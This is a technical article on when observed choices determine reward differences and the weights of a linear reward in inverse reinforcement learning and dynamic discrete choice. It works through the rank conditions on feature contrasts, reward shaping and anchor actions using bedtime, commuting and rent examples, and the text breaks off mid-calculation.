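# When Recovered Reward Differences Determine the Parameters of a Linear Reward in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

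## From observed choices to reward differences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, from a record of the agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and computes good behaviour. Researchers studied the inverse problem before it had this name. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who observes optimal policies can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, and that economists took up related problems in the 1970s.

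Economists call their version of inverse reinforcement learning dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and includes examples with very different purposes. Google Maps fitted a reward model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to recommend better routes. Economists fitted a model of car ownership to Danish data to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars. Reproducing good driving may be enough for recommending routes, but the tax forecast depends on having the preferences right because it applies them to a policy with little precedent in the data.

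Analysts often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as travel time, distance and hilliness, and want to recover the weights from behaviour. This takes two steps: inferring the reward differences between actions from behaviour, then inferring the weights from those differences. The second step is linear algebra, and whether the differences determine the weights depends on the rank of a matrix of feature differences. The first step is harder than it looks, because an agent who plans ahead considers future rewards as well as the immediate one.

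### States, actions and long-run value

Suppose a person decides every night whether to go to bed early or stay up late. Her state s is how she feels that evening, rested or tired, and her action a is the bedtime she chooses. The transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) give the chance of each state tomorrow given tonight's state and action. For simplicity, assume that an early night always leaves her rested and a late night always leaves her tired. The reward r(s,a) is what the evening itself is worth to her. The discount factor β, where 0 ≤ β < 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each day it is delayed. At β = 0.9, a reward tomorrow counts nine tenths as much as the same reward tonight. A decision problem with these ingredients, in which tomorrow's state depends only on tonight's state and action, is called a Markov decision process.

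A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value V(s) is the expected discounted total reward she collects from state s onwards if she acts optimally. The long-run action value Q(s,a) is the same total but with tonight's action fixed at a, so it adds tonight's reward to the discounted value of the state that action leads to. A late night can have a high r and a low Q if the film is good but the next morning is bad.

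### Softmax choice

If she always took the action with the highest Q, an observer would learn very little from watching her. Cao and colleagues give the extreme case of a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every action optimal and so fits any record of choices. A reward of 1 for whatever she did in each state and 0 for everything else also fits. Moreover, real people do different things in what looks to an observer like the same state, which a strict maximiser with a unique best action would never do.

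Both literatures therefore work with a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

The values themselves satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

The log of the summed exponentials is a smoothed maximum. It is at least the largest Q in the state and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. For a given reward, the equation has exactly one bounded solution. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this by a contraction argument. If two candidate Q functions differ by at most d anywhere, applying the right-hand side to both gives functions that differ by at most βd. Applying it to two solutions would leave both unchanged, so the gap between them must be zero.

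The two fields explain the randomness in the agent's choices differently. In the machine-learning version, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its policy, −Σ π log π, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. At a given state, the agent picks probabilities q to maximise Σ q_a Q(s,a) plus the entropy of q. Setting the derivative to zero gives q_a proportional to exp Q(s,a), and substituting this back gives a maximum of log Σ exp Q. In the economists' version, the agent always picks the best action, but the value of each action includes a random shock, such as a sudden headache, that the agent sees and the observer does not. If the shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution (also called type 1 extreme value) with unit scale and mean zero, then the probability that action a is best is given by the same softmax formula, and the expected value of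 the best action is again log Σ exp Q.

The equations coincide, and Kang proves formally that the same reward and discount factor produce the same Q, policy and distribution of trajectories under both interpretations. Data on states and actions therefore cannot distinguish between them. Economists may still prefer their own interpretation, since, as Rawat and Rust remark, it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Identification results from either field still apply in the other, and economists proved several of them first.

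By convention, these formulas set the scale of the shocks, or the weight on entropy, to one. With any other value, every Q in the softmax would be divided by that value. Setting it to one fixes the units of the recovered reward.

### What choices reveal first

Divide the softmax probability of one action by that of another in the same state. The denominators cancel, and taking logs leaves

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

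So the log-odds of two actions equal the difference in their long-run values. Hotz and Miller (1993) proved in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* that the map from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible whenever the shocks have a well-defined joint density. With Gumbel shocks, the inverse is given by these log-odds.

The choice probabilities are estimated by counting. If she is tired on 200 evenings and stays up late on 40 of them, the estimate of π(late|tired) is 0.2, and it converges to the true probability as the number of tired evenings grows. The coverage of the data is the set of state-action pairs for which the data give a usable choice probability, and the calculation uses only those pairs. The transition probabilities are estimated by similar counts. Economists use the term rational expectations for the assumption that the agent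 believed these same probabilities. β is usually treated as known too.

What the log-odds do not give is reward. Choose a reference action a₀, here the early night, and write Δr(s,a) = r(s,a) − r(s,a₀) for the reward contrast of action a in state s. The soft Bellman equation then says

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = Δr(s,a) + β { E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a₀] }

where E[V(s′)|s,a] is the expected value of tomorrow's state after action a. The left side is observable. The right side mixes what she likes tonight with what she expects of tomorrow. If she stays up late half the time when rested, perhaps late and early nights are equally pleasant, or perhaps she loves late nights and dreads the day after by exactly as much.

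### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

That ambiguity consists exactly of the shaping terms f(s) − βE[f(s′)|s,a], where f is any function of the state. Each term adds f(s) to the reward in the current state and subtracts the discounted expected value of f at the next state. Adding it leaves the softmax policy unchanged.

The proof needs only a guess and a check. Call the new reward r̃ and guess that the new action value is Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + f(s). Adding f(s) to every action value in a state adds f(s) to the log of the summed exponentials, so the new state value would be V(s) + f(s). Put this into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for r̃:

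r(s,a) + f(s) − βE[f(s′)|s,a] + βE[V(s′) + f(s′)|s,a] = Q(s,a) + f(s)

The terms in f(s′) cancel and we get the guess back, so the guess solves the equation, and it is the only solution because the equation has just one. In the softmax formula, the factor exp f(s) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

No other change of reward has this property. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), any reward that produces the policy π satisfies

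r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)|s,a]

If two rewards have the same policy, subtracting this formula for one from the formula for the other cancels the log π terms and leaves a shaping term, with f equal to the difference of the two value functions. Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that replacing V in the formula with any function v of the state gives the only reward for which v is the value function and π is the softmax policy. Choosing v = 0 gives r = log π, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. It reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly but is generally not the true reward.

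In the bedtime example, suppose she stays up late half the time when rested and a fifth of the time when tired, with β = 0.9. The reward log π fits these choices, and so does the reward we get by shaping it with f(rested) = 2 and f(tired) = 0.

| State | Bedtime | Probability | log π as reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Early | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.49 |
| Rested | Late | 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.31 |
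| Tired | Early | 0.8 | −0.22 | −2.02 |
| Tired | Late | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

Under log π, the reward contrast of a late night is 0 when she is rested and −1.39 when she is tired, so she is indifferent to staying up when rested and dislikes it when tired. Under the shaped reward, the contrasts are 1.80 and 0.41, so she enjoys late nights in both states and holds back only because of their effect on the next day. The sign of the contrast in the tired state has flipped. The two rewards are observationally equivalent because they imply the same probability for every choice on every night.

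The two rewards stop being equivalent when the transition probabilities change. Suppose she takes a job that starts at noon, so she wakes up rested whatever her bedtime. Her choice no longer affects tomorrow's state, so only the difference in immediate reward between the two actions matters. With log π as her reward, she stays up late with probability 0.50 when rested and 0.20 when tired, as before. With the shaped reward, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.60. Rawat and Rust note that rewards that are observationally equivalent under one set of transition probabilities can predict different behaviour under another. The econirl documentation page *Identification and Anchors*, which covers estimators of these models, states that a method can match choices and still leave the reward undetermined.

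Cao and colleagues measure the ambiguity by counting free values. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so a policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent log-odds. This leaves |S| free values, one value of f for each state. In the bedtime example, there are four rewards, two log-odds and two free values. More data of the same kind makes the estimates of the log-odds more precise but doesn't reduce the number of free values.

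Similar results predate the softmax version. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) wanted to speed up learning by adding intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy. They showed that adding a difference of potentials, which is the shaping term before taking expectations, always preserves the optimal policy, and that no other additive bonus is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the decision process. Their result applies to strict maximisers, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends it to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies. Shaping accounts for all the rewards that fit a softmax agent, but Cao and colleagues note that it does not account for all those that fit a strict maximiser in one fixed environment.

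### Why reward contrasts need a further assumption

It is tempting to think that shaping only disturbs the level of reward in each state, and that contrasts between actions are safe because levels cancel. The f(s) part does cancel. The other part changes the contrast of action a by

−β { E[f(s′)|s,a] − E[f(s′)|s,a₀] }

This is zero for every f only if β = 0, meaning the agent ignores the future, or if both actions lead to the same distribution over next states. Neither condition holds for the person choosing a bedtime or in most problems where planning matters.

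Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, explicitly distinguish static from dynamic choice in this way. They call a model identified if different sets of underlying quantities always imply different choice probabilities. In a two-period model, they show that exactly one set of utilities for the remaining actions fits the data once the analyst has fixed the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present utility and future value of a reference action. If the analyst fixes these differently, a different set of utilities fits equally well. Differences in utility between actions follow directly from choice probabilities in the static case, but in the dynamic case the future value of the reference action must also be given.

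Given the discount factor and the shock distribution, choices still determine the difference in expected value between two plans. One plan is to take action a now and the reference action next period, and the other is to take the reference action both times. Both plans are followed by optimal choices. In the bedtime example, this compares a late night followed by an early one with two early nights. The difference includes the lower reward from being tired tomorrow, so it is not the reward contrast for tonight.

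Recovering reward contrasts from a dynamic problem therefore requires an assumption from outside the choice data. Usually, the analyst takes the reward of one action, called the anchor action, as known in every state. In some problems, the analyst can instead restrict the form of the reward or observe the same preferences in a second environment. The contrasts are only as credible as the assumption used to recover them, however precisely the analyst estimates them.

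### From reward contrasts to weights

Suppose the reward contrasts are known and the reward is linear, r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ, where φ(s,a) is a vector of d known features of taking action a in state s, and the parameter vector θ contains the d weights. Cao and colleagues remark that working with features helps in fitting a model without changing the problem much. That is fair if the goal is to recover the reward function, but recovering θ raises the further question of whether the weights are unique, because two different weight vectors can produce the same rewards or the same reward contrasts.

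Subtract the reference action's features in the same way as its reward, and write Δφ(s,a) = φ(s,a) − φ(s,a₀) for the feature contrast. Linearity gives Δr(s,a) = Δφ(s,a)ᵀθ for each pair. Stack the reward contrasts of the covered pairs into a vector y, and the feature contrasts into a matrix X with one row per pair and one column per feature. All the equations together read

y = Xθ

This X is the contrast matrix. Its null space is the set of vectors v with Xv = 0. Adding a nonzero v from this set to θ changes the weights but not the recovered contrasts, since X(θ + v) = Xθ. So y determines θ if and only if the null space contains only the zero vector. This is the same as X having full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

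We can describe the bedtime problem with four features, each equal to 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise: a late night, a late night while tired, being rested, and being tired. With the early night as reference, the late night's row in X is (1, 0, 0, 0) when she is rested and (1, 1, 0, 0) when she is tired. The last two columns are zero because bedtime does not change whether she is rested or tired that evening. The null space of X consists of all vectors (0, 0, c, d), so the contrasts determine the weights on a late night and a late night while tired, but not the weights on being rested or being tired.

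But the weights are unique only for a given y, and the choice data alone did not determine y. The weight on a late night is 0 if log π is the reward and 1.80 if the shaped reward is correct. The weight on a late night while tired is −1.39 in both cases, because this particular shaping moved the two contrasts by the same amount. A rank calculation on X cannot detect the discrepancy, since X contains only features. An analyst can therefore have a contrast matrix of full column rank and a unique θ that is wrong because the reward differences in y were wrong.

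A reward has a finite parameter vector if θ has finitely many entries, four in the example. This doesn't guarantee that the estimate of each entry is finite. A softmax policy with finite Q gives every action positive probability, so the true log-odds are finite. But a short record may contain no late nights among the tired evenings. The observed frequency is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and a likelihood-based estimate of a weight can diverge.

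## One choice among three options: the rank theorem and how it fails

The bedtime problem was hard because tonight's choice affects tomorrow. Suppose instead that a woman decides on a Saturday evening whether to stay home, take the bus into town or take a taxi, and that her choice doesn't affect any later evening. The long-run value of each action is then its reward, so the log-odds of two actions equal their reward contrast with no further assumption. The only remaining step is to recover the weights from the contrasts.

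The analyst describes each option by two features: travel time in tens of minutes and cost in dollars. Staying home is the reference action, with features (0, 0). The bus takes 20 minutes and costs $1, so its features are (2, 1). The taxi takes 10 minutes and costs $3, so its features are (1, 3). Her true weights are θ = (−0.5, −0.2), which means that ten minutes of travel cost her 0.5 units of reward and a dollar costs her 0.2. The reward contrasts are

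bus: 2(−0.5) + 1(−0.2) = −1.2

taxi: 1(−0.5) + 3(−0.2) = −1.1

The softmax formula turns these into probabilities of 0.612 for staying home, 0.184 for the bus and 0.204 for the taxi. An analyst who watches 1,000 such evenings might count 612 at home, 184 bus trips and 204 taxi trips. The analyst can then recover the contrasts from the counts, since log(184/612) is about −1.20 and log(204/612) is about −1.10. From here on, we treat y = (−1.2, −1.1) as known exactly.

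### The theorem and its proof

The contrast matrix has one row for the bus and one for the taxi:

X = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

**Theorem.** Suppose y = Xθ. Then θ is the only parameter vector that satisfies this equation if and only if X has full column rank.

**Proof.** Suppose X has full column rank and some θ′ also satisfies Xθ′ = y. Subtracting Xθ = y gives X(θ′ − θ) = 0. Because X has full column rank, θ′ − θ must be zero, so θ′ = θ. Conversely, if X does not have full column rank, some nonzero v satisfies Xv = 0, and θ + v is a second solution, as in the bedtime problem.

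The second half of the proof does not depend on the estimation method. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank* therefore concludes that no estimator using only the contrasts can distinguish the two vectors.

When the solution is unique, there is a formula for it. Multiply both sides of y = Xθ by Xᵀ to get the normal equations:

XᵀXθ = Xᵀy

The matrix XᵀX is square, with d rows and d columns. If XᵀXv = 0, then vᵀXᵀXv = 0 too, and this number is the squared length of Xv, so Xv = 0. So XᵀX is invertible exactly when X has full column rank, and in that case

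θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

In the example, XᵀX = [[5, 5], [5, 10]] and Xᵀy = (−3.5, −4.5). Writing θ₁ for the weight on time and θ₂ for the weight on cost, the normal equations are

5θ₁ + 5θ₂ = −3.5

5θ₁ + 10θ₂ = −4.5

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 5θ₂ = −1. So θ₂ = −0.2 and θ₁ = −0.5, which are the true weights.

Choosing θ to minimise the squared length of y − Xθ gives the same equations, because the derivative of the squared length is −2Xᵀ(y − Xθ). The analyst can therefore use the formula when there are more contrasts than weights and sampling error keeps any θ from fitting them all exactly. With flexible reward models, even the true contrasts can lie outside the span of X's columns, and interpreting θ is then a separate problem.

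### How many contrasts are enough

Each row of X is one contrast, so the rank of X cannot exceed the number of contrasts. Determining all d weights requires d linearly independent contrasts. One choice among three options supplies two contrasts, so it can determine at most two weights.

Two reward differences can't determine three weights. Suppose the analyst decides that being in town must be worth something, and adds a third feature equal to 1 for the bus and the taxi and 0 for staying home. X now has two rows and three columns, and its null space contains (2, 1, −5). The weights (−0.5, −0.2, 0) and (−0.9, −0.4, 1) both give y = (−1.2, −1.1). Under the first set, the traveller doesn't care about being in town. Under the second, she enjoys it and minds the journey about twice as much.

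A thousand more Saturdays with the same fares and travel times would not determine the weights, because they would only repeat the same two rows. A Saturday with a $5 taxi fare would add the row (1, 5, 1), which raises the rank to three and determines the weights. The two weight vectors give that taxi ride different rewards relative to staying home, −1.5 and −1.9.

*Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification* (Lee and Oh, 2026) studies which menus to offer a softmax chooser, who picks one item from each, when the analyst controls the menus. Lee and Oh assume that the differences between the items' feature vectors span all d dimensions, which is the same requirement as full column rank. Under their criterion, which limits the worst-case uncertainty over menus, some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different menus, or three when there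 are two weights.

### Two weight vectors, one record of choices

Now go back to two features and put the taxi in heavy traffic, on a cheaper tariff. It takes 40 minutes and costs $2, so its features are (4, 2). With the same θ, the contrasts are y = (−1.2, −2.4), and

X = [[2, 1], [4, 2]]

The taxi's row is twice the bus's row, so its contrast can be calculated from the bus's and adds no information about the weights. There are still two contrasts and two weights, but the contrasts no longer determine the weights. The normal equations don't determine them either, because XᵀX = [[20, 10], [10, 5]] has determinant 20·5 − 10·10 = 0 and so has no inverse.

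The vector v = (1, −2) is in the null space, since 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0 and 4·1 + 2·(−2) = 0. Adding it to θ gives (0.5, −2.2), the weights of someone who enjoys long journeys and hates spending money. The contrasts are the same as before:

bus: 2(0.5) + 1(−2.2) = −1.2

taxi: 4(0.5) + 2(−2.2) = −2.4

So the two weight vectors predict the same probability for every option she has faced, but their predictions differ when the quick taxi with features (1, 3) returns. Its reward relative to staying home is −1.1 under θ and 0.5 − 6.6 = −6.1 under θ + v. If it were the only alternative to staying home, she would take it on 25 per cent of evenings under θ and 0.2 per cent under θ + v. Anyone deciding whether to run quick taxis needs to know which prediction is right, and the record of slow taxis and buses cannot determine that.

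Even knowing θ would not be enough for that forecast, because the softmax rule must also hold for the enlarged menu. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) gives the example of a child choosing between a bicycle and a pony. If the two are equally attractive and a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in colour, the softmax formula gives each option a probability of one third. More plausibly, the pony keeps its probability of one half and the two bicycles share the rest. This error comes from the choice model, and a contrast matrix of full column rank does not prevent it.

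Any two solutions of y = Xθ differ by a vector in the null space, so the whole solution set is θ plus the null space. In the example, it is the line of points

(−0.5 + t, −0.2 − 2t), for any real number t

These are the points where 2θ₁ + θ₂ = −1.2. Along this line, the quick taxi's reward is −1.1 − 5t, which takes every real value as t varies.

Outside knowledge can shorten the line of possible weights. If the analyst is sure that the traveller likes neither travel time nor expense, both weights must be zero or negative, so θ₁ lies between −0.6 and 0. The quick taxi's reward then lies between −3.6 and −0.6, which still allows anything from a 3 per cent to a 35 per cent chance of taking the taxi over staying home. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) infers payoffs from the play of two opponents. When the weights are not unique, it also estimates the set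 of feasible weights rather than selecting one.

Near-proportionality is harder to spot than exact proportionality. A taxi at (4, 2.1) passes the rank test, but small errors in the contrasts then produce large errors in the weights. This is a problem when the contrasts are estimated from finite data or with a penalty.

### The minimum-norm solution

Software often returns a single answer anyway. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, the point of the solution set closest to zero. Here the squared length is

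(−0.5 + t)² + (−0.2 − 2t)²

Its derivative is 10t − 0.2, so the minimum is at t = 0.02 and the solution is (−0.48, −0.24). This is a multiple of (2, 1), the direction of the rows of X, because the shortest solution always lies in the row space, the set of weighted sums of the rows. Any θ is the sum of a part in the row space and a perpendicular part in the null space. All solutions have the same row-space part, because moving between them changes only the null-space part. The squared length of θ is the sum of the squared lengths of the two parts, so it is smallest when the null-space part is zero.

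An analyst can get this solution without deliberately choosing it. Least-squares routines based on the pseudoinverse return it, as does gradient ascent on the softmax likelihood if it starts from zero weights and converges. In the derivative given in Bierlaire's *Maximum likelihood estimation*, each observed choice contributes every option's features, multiplied by an indicator (1 if she chose that option, 0 if not) minus the option's predicted probability. These multipliers sum to zero over the options, so each step is a combination of feature contrasts, and weights that start at zero stay in the row space.

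The minimum-norm solution depends on the units, so (−0.48, −0.24) is close to the true weights only by chance. If time is measured in minutes instead of tens of minutes, the bus becomes (20, 1), the slow taxi becomes (40, 2), and the minimum-norm solution is about (−0.060, −0.003). Converted back to the old units, that is −0.599 for ten minutes and −0.003 for a dollar.

| Weights | Ten minutes | One dollar | Dollars she would pay to save ten minutes | Quick taxi (1, 3) |
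|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −0.5 | −0.2 | 2.50 | −1.10 |
| Minimum norm, time in tens of minutes | −0.48 | −0.24 | 2.00 | −1.20 |
| Minimum norm, time in minutes | −0.599 | −0.003 | 200 | −0.61 |

All three rows fit the observed contrasts perfectly. The last two differ only because the analyst changed the unit of time. The minimum-norm solution, the one closest to zero, depends on the units of the features, and nothing in the choice data determines which units to use. Choosing that solution is therefore a convention. It is convenient for reproducing the observed choices but a bad basis for claiming to know how the woman trades time against money.

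Lee and Oh adopt an equivalent convention when their spanning condition fails. They drop the part of θ perpendicular to all the feature differences and work in the smaller space, "without loss of generality". They prove that this leaves every choice probability unchanged for all menus made up of the original items. The proof does not extend to a new item, such as the quick taxi, whose features differ from the others in a direction the original items never varied.

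### Combinations of weights that remain determined

The data can still constrain θ when they don't determine it uniquely. In the traffic example, 2θ₁ + θ₂ equals −1.2 at every solution, so an analyst can predict that a longer bus ride with features (6, 3) has a reward of −3.6, three times the bus's reward.

In general, for a vector c of d known coefficients, all solutions give the same value of cᵀθ if and only if c lies in the row space of X. If it does, then c = Xᵀw for some vector w, and cᵀθ = wᵀXθ = wᵀy, which involves only the known contrasts. If it doesn't, c is the sum of a row-space part and a nonzero null-space part n. Replacing θ with θ + n leaves y unchanged but changes cᵀθ by cᵀn, which equals the squared length of n and so is not zero.

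The quick taxi's feature vector is (1, 3) = (2, 1) − (1, −2), where (2, 1) is the bus's feature vector and (1, −2) is the null-space vector v. The data determine the bus's reward but not the component of the weights along v, so they don't determine the quick taxi's reward. The weights on time and cost correspond to c = (1, 0) and c = (0, 1). Neither vector is a multiple of (2, 1), so the data determine neither weight.

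In *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026) obtain the corresponding result for the likelihood of a broad family of choice models, including softmax. They split the parameter vector into a part inside the span of the feature comparisons, which they call the estimable component, and a part perpendicular to that span. The likelihood does not depend on the perpendicular part, so only the estimable component can have a unique estimate.

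A common failure involves a characteristic of the person, such as income. Suppose the people in a dataset choose only between the bus and the taxi, and an analyst who thinks income affects the appeal of both gives it a separate weight for each. In the contrast between the two options, income is multiplied by the difference between the weights. Adding the same number to both weights leaves the contrast unchanged, so only their difference is determined. McFadden describes this structure for binary choice and says that it requires a normalisation, such as making the two weights sum to zero. That normalisation is a convention, like the minimum-norm solution, and here both pick out the same point. It is harmless if the analyst reports only the difference between the weights.

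### Changing the reference action

Staying home was the reference action because its features were zero, which kept the arithmetic short. The rank of X would have been the same with any other choice. Xv = 0 means that Δφ(s,a)ᵀv = 0, or equivalently φ(s,a)ᵀv = φ(s,a₀)ᵀv, for every covered action. So v is in the null space exactly when, within each state, φ(s,a)ᵀv is the same for all covered actions, including the reference. This condition doesn't depend on which action is a₀, so the null space is the same for every reference action. The rank is too, because it equals d minus the dimension of the null space. The argument applies to each state separately, so different states can have different reference actions.

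Take the original menu again, with the bus as reference. The row for staying home is (−2, −1) and the row for the taxi is (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). The contrasts are y = (1.2, 0.1). Now

XᵀX = [[5, 0], [0, 5]] and Xᵀy = (−2.5, −1)

so θ = (−0.5, −0.2) again, this time by dividing by 5. The matrix in the normal equations did change. With estimated contrasts and more of them than weights, unweighted least squares can give slightly different answers for different reference actions, because the errors enter the sum of squares differently. But a change of reference cannot create or remove a null-space direction.

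The likelihood depends on comparisons between the chosen option and each rejected one, so it has no reference action. Sablica and colleagues prove that, whichever options people chose, the feature differences in these comparisons span the same space as the feature differences from a fixed baseline. Checking the rank of X therefore also checks which directions the likelihood can distinguish.

Changing the reference action only rearranges known quantities, but a different anchor action replaces one assumption about preferences with another, so in a dynamic problem it can change the contrasts.

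### McFadden's condition

The theorem is ordinary linear algebra, and researchers studying choice relied on it long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. Fitting weights to transformed choice frequencies by least squares goes back to Berkson in 1944. In his survey, McFadden describes this method for choices between two options and notes that, under the "usual rank and limit conditions" of least squares, the estimates converge to the true weights as the number of repeated choices grows. Theil extended the method to softmax choice among several options in 1969.

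McFadden's 1974 chapter on conditional logit, the economists' name for softmax choice with weighted features, made the rank condition an explicit axiom. The axiom concerns a matrix with one row for each option on each menu. Each row is the option's features minus the menu's average features, where the average is weighted by the choice probabilities. The rank of the matrix must equal the number of feature weights. Mugnier (2020), in *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, adapts the axiom to repeated yes-or-no choices by the same people.

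This condition is equivalent to a condition on feature contrasts. A vector v is in the null space of McFadden's matrix if the dot product of v with each option's features equals the menu's average. This happens exactly when the dot product is the same for all options, which is the condition for Xv = 0.

The weighted averages appear because McFadden worked with the likelihood. For softmax choice, the second derivative of the log-likelihood in a direction v is minus the variance of φ(a)ᵀv across the options on the menu, summed over observed choices. A variance cannot be negative, so the log-likelihood never curves upwards. The variance on a menu is zero only if φ(a)ᵀv is the same for every option. McFadden's survey describes the log-likelihood as strictly concave, which rules out two separate maxima, but by the variance formula this is correct only when the contrasts have full column rank.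 Bierlaire, crediting the 1974 chapter, adds that the result needs "some relatively weak conditions". In the traffic example, the log-likelihood is constant in the direction (1, −2), so parameters that differ by a multiple of (1, −2) fit equally well.

Full column rank guarantees at most one maximum, but not that one exists. Suppose the woman faces the original menu, which has full column rank, but never takes the taxi in a short record. Moving the weights along (1, −2) leaves the contrast between the bus and staying home unchanged and lowers the taxi's reward by 5 for each unit. The predicted probability of the taxi falls towards zero and the likelihood keeps rising, so no finite weights maximise it. McFadden's next axiom rules this out by requiring that no nonzero direction favour the chosen option at least weakly over every rejected option in every observation. Mugnier reports that, under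 the rank condition, this requirement is necessary and sufficient for a finite and unique estimate.

Software may not warn the user when the estimate does not exist. Mugnier built an artificial dataset of ten people over three periods with a single feature, in which people choose "yes" exactly when the feature exceeds 0.5. The conditional logit command in the statistics package Stata returned a weight of about 592 with a standard error of 855 million and no warning. Sablica and colleagues prove that whether a finite maximum exists doesn't depend on the rank of X. When X is rank deficient, a finite maximum can still exist, but it is then one of infinitely many.

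### The condition in inverse reinforcement learning

Recent work on inverse reinforcement learning has restated the rank condition for games and for sequences of decisions. In the games of Liao and colleagues, each player follows a softmax policy, and the log-odds of a player's actions depend on the opponent's strategy. Each row of the matrix is therefore a feature contrast averaged over that strategy, so the rank depends on the observed behaviour as well as the features. With m actions for one player and n for the other, there are m + n − 2 equations, and the d weights are unique if and only if the matrix has rank d. For sequences of decisions, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that two weight vectors produce the same distribution of trajectories if and only if their difference lies in the null space of a matrix of second derivatives, the counterpart of McFadden's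 curvature.

EconIRL states the theorem in the form used here, for a stack of reward contrasts already recovered from a dynamic problem, and proves uniqueness from the normal equations. An earlier version of the page also called feature rank the identification condition for estimators that fit weights directly to dynamic choices. The later version drops that claim because an action can reveal a weight through the future states it leads to, even if the feature contrasts for that weight are zero in the current choice. It treats full column rank of X as sufficient but not necessary for those estimators.

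The sufficiency of the rank condition also relies on an anchor action. Suppose one feature is a shaping term, f(s) − βE[f(s′)|s,a]. It can differ between actions and so add a linearly independent column to X, but its weight has no effect on the softmax policy. If the anchor action's features are zero in every state, no such feature can exist, because f(s) would have to equal βE[f(s′)|s,a₀] everywhere, and with β below 1 only f = 0 satisfies that.

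## A two-state problem: what anchoring an action fixes

The analyst of the Saturday traveller's choices needed no anchor action, because those choices had no effect on later evenings.

In this example, a tenant's choices do affect her future. She pays either a low rent (state L) or a high rent (state H). Each year she can stay in her flat, which keeps her rent the same, or switch flats, which moves her to the other rent. Her reward for the year is 1 if she stays at the low rent, 0 if she stays at the high rent, and −0.5 if she switches from either. Her discount factor is β = 0.5, which is low for a yearly decision but keeps the arithmetic short. With these values, the solution to the soft Bellman equation gives a probability of staying of about 0.876 in L and 0.510 in H.

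The true reward contrasts, switch minus stay, are −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 in L and −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 in H. An analyst who knows the choice probabilities, the transitions and β wants to recover these two numbers.

### The anchor theorem

**Theorem.** Suppose the analyst knows the softmax policy π, the transition probabilities, β, and the reward r₀(s) of the anchor action a₀ in every state s. Suppose also that a₀ has positive probability in every state. Then only one combination of reward function r, V and Q is consistent with this information.

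**Proof.** The log-odds give the differences Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀), so the analyst knows every Q in a state after finding Q(s,a₀). Two equations contain this quantity. The softmax formula at the anchor gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s), and the soft Bellman equation at the anchor gives Q(s,a₀) = r₀(s) + βE[V(s′)|s,a₀]. Setting them equal leaves an equation in V alone:

V(s) = r₀(s) + βE[V(s′)|s,a₀] − log π(a₀|s)

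V enters the right-hand side only through a discounted average, so the contraction argument for the soft Bellman equation applies here too, and there is exactly one bounded solution. With V known, the softmax formula gives Q(s,a₀), the log-odds give every other Q(s,a), and rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βE[V(s′)|s,a]

This completes the proof. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar. Kang's proof sets the anchor's reward to zero and allows a different anchor action in each state. The version that allows any known anchor reward r₀(s) is from econirl.

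The equation for V is linear, although the soft Bellman equation is not, because the observed policy replaces the log of summed exponentials. The term −log π(a₀|s) is the amount by which V(s) exceeds the value of taking the anchor now and choosing freely afterwards. It is small when she nearly always chooses the anchor and large when she rarely does. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly shows that V(s) is the expected discounted sum of r₀ − log π(a₀|·) along the path she would follow if she always took the anchor. The analyst therefore needs the anchor's choice probability in every state on that path, including states that are rare in the data.

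### Recovering the tenant's rewards

Let staying be the anchor, with its true rewards of 1 in L and 0 in H. The logs of the staying probabilities are −0.132 and −0.673. Staying leaves the rent unchanged, so each state has its own equation:

V(L) = 1 + 0.5V(L) + 0.132, so V(L) = 2.264

V(H) = 0 + 0.5V(H) + 0.673, so V(H) = 1.346

Adding the logs back gives Q(L,stay) = 2.132 and Q(H,stay) = 0.673. The log-odds of switching against staying are −1.959 in L and −0.041 in H, so Q(L,switch) = 0.173 and Q(H,switch) = 0.632. Switching from L leads to H and the reverse, so the rewards are

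r(L,switch) = 0.173 − 0.5(1.346) = −0.5

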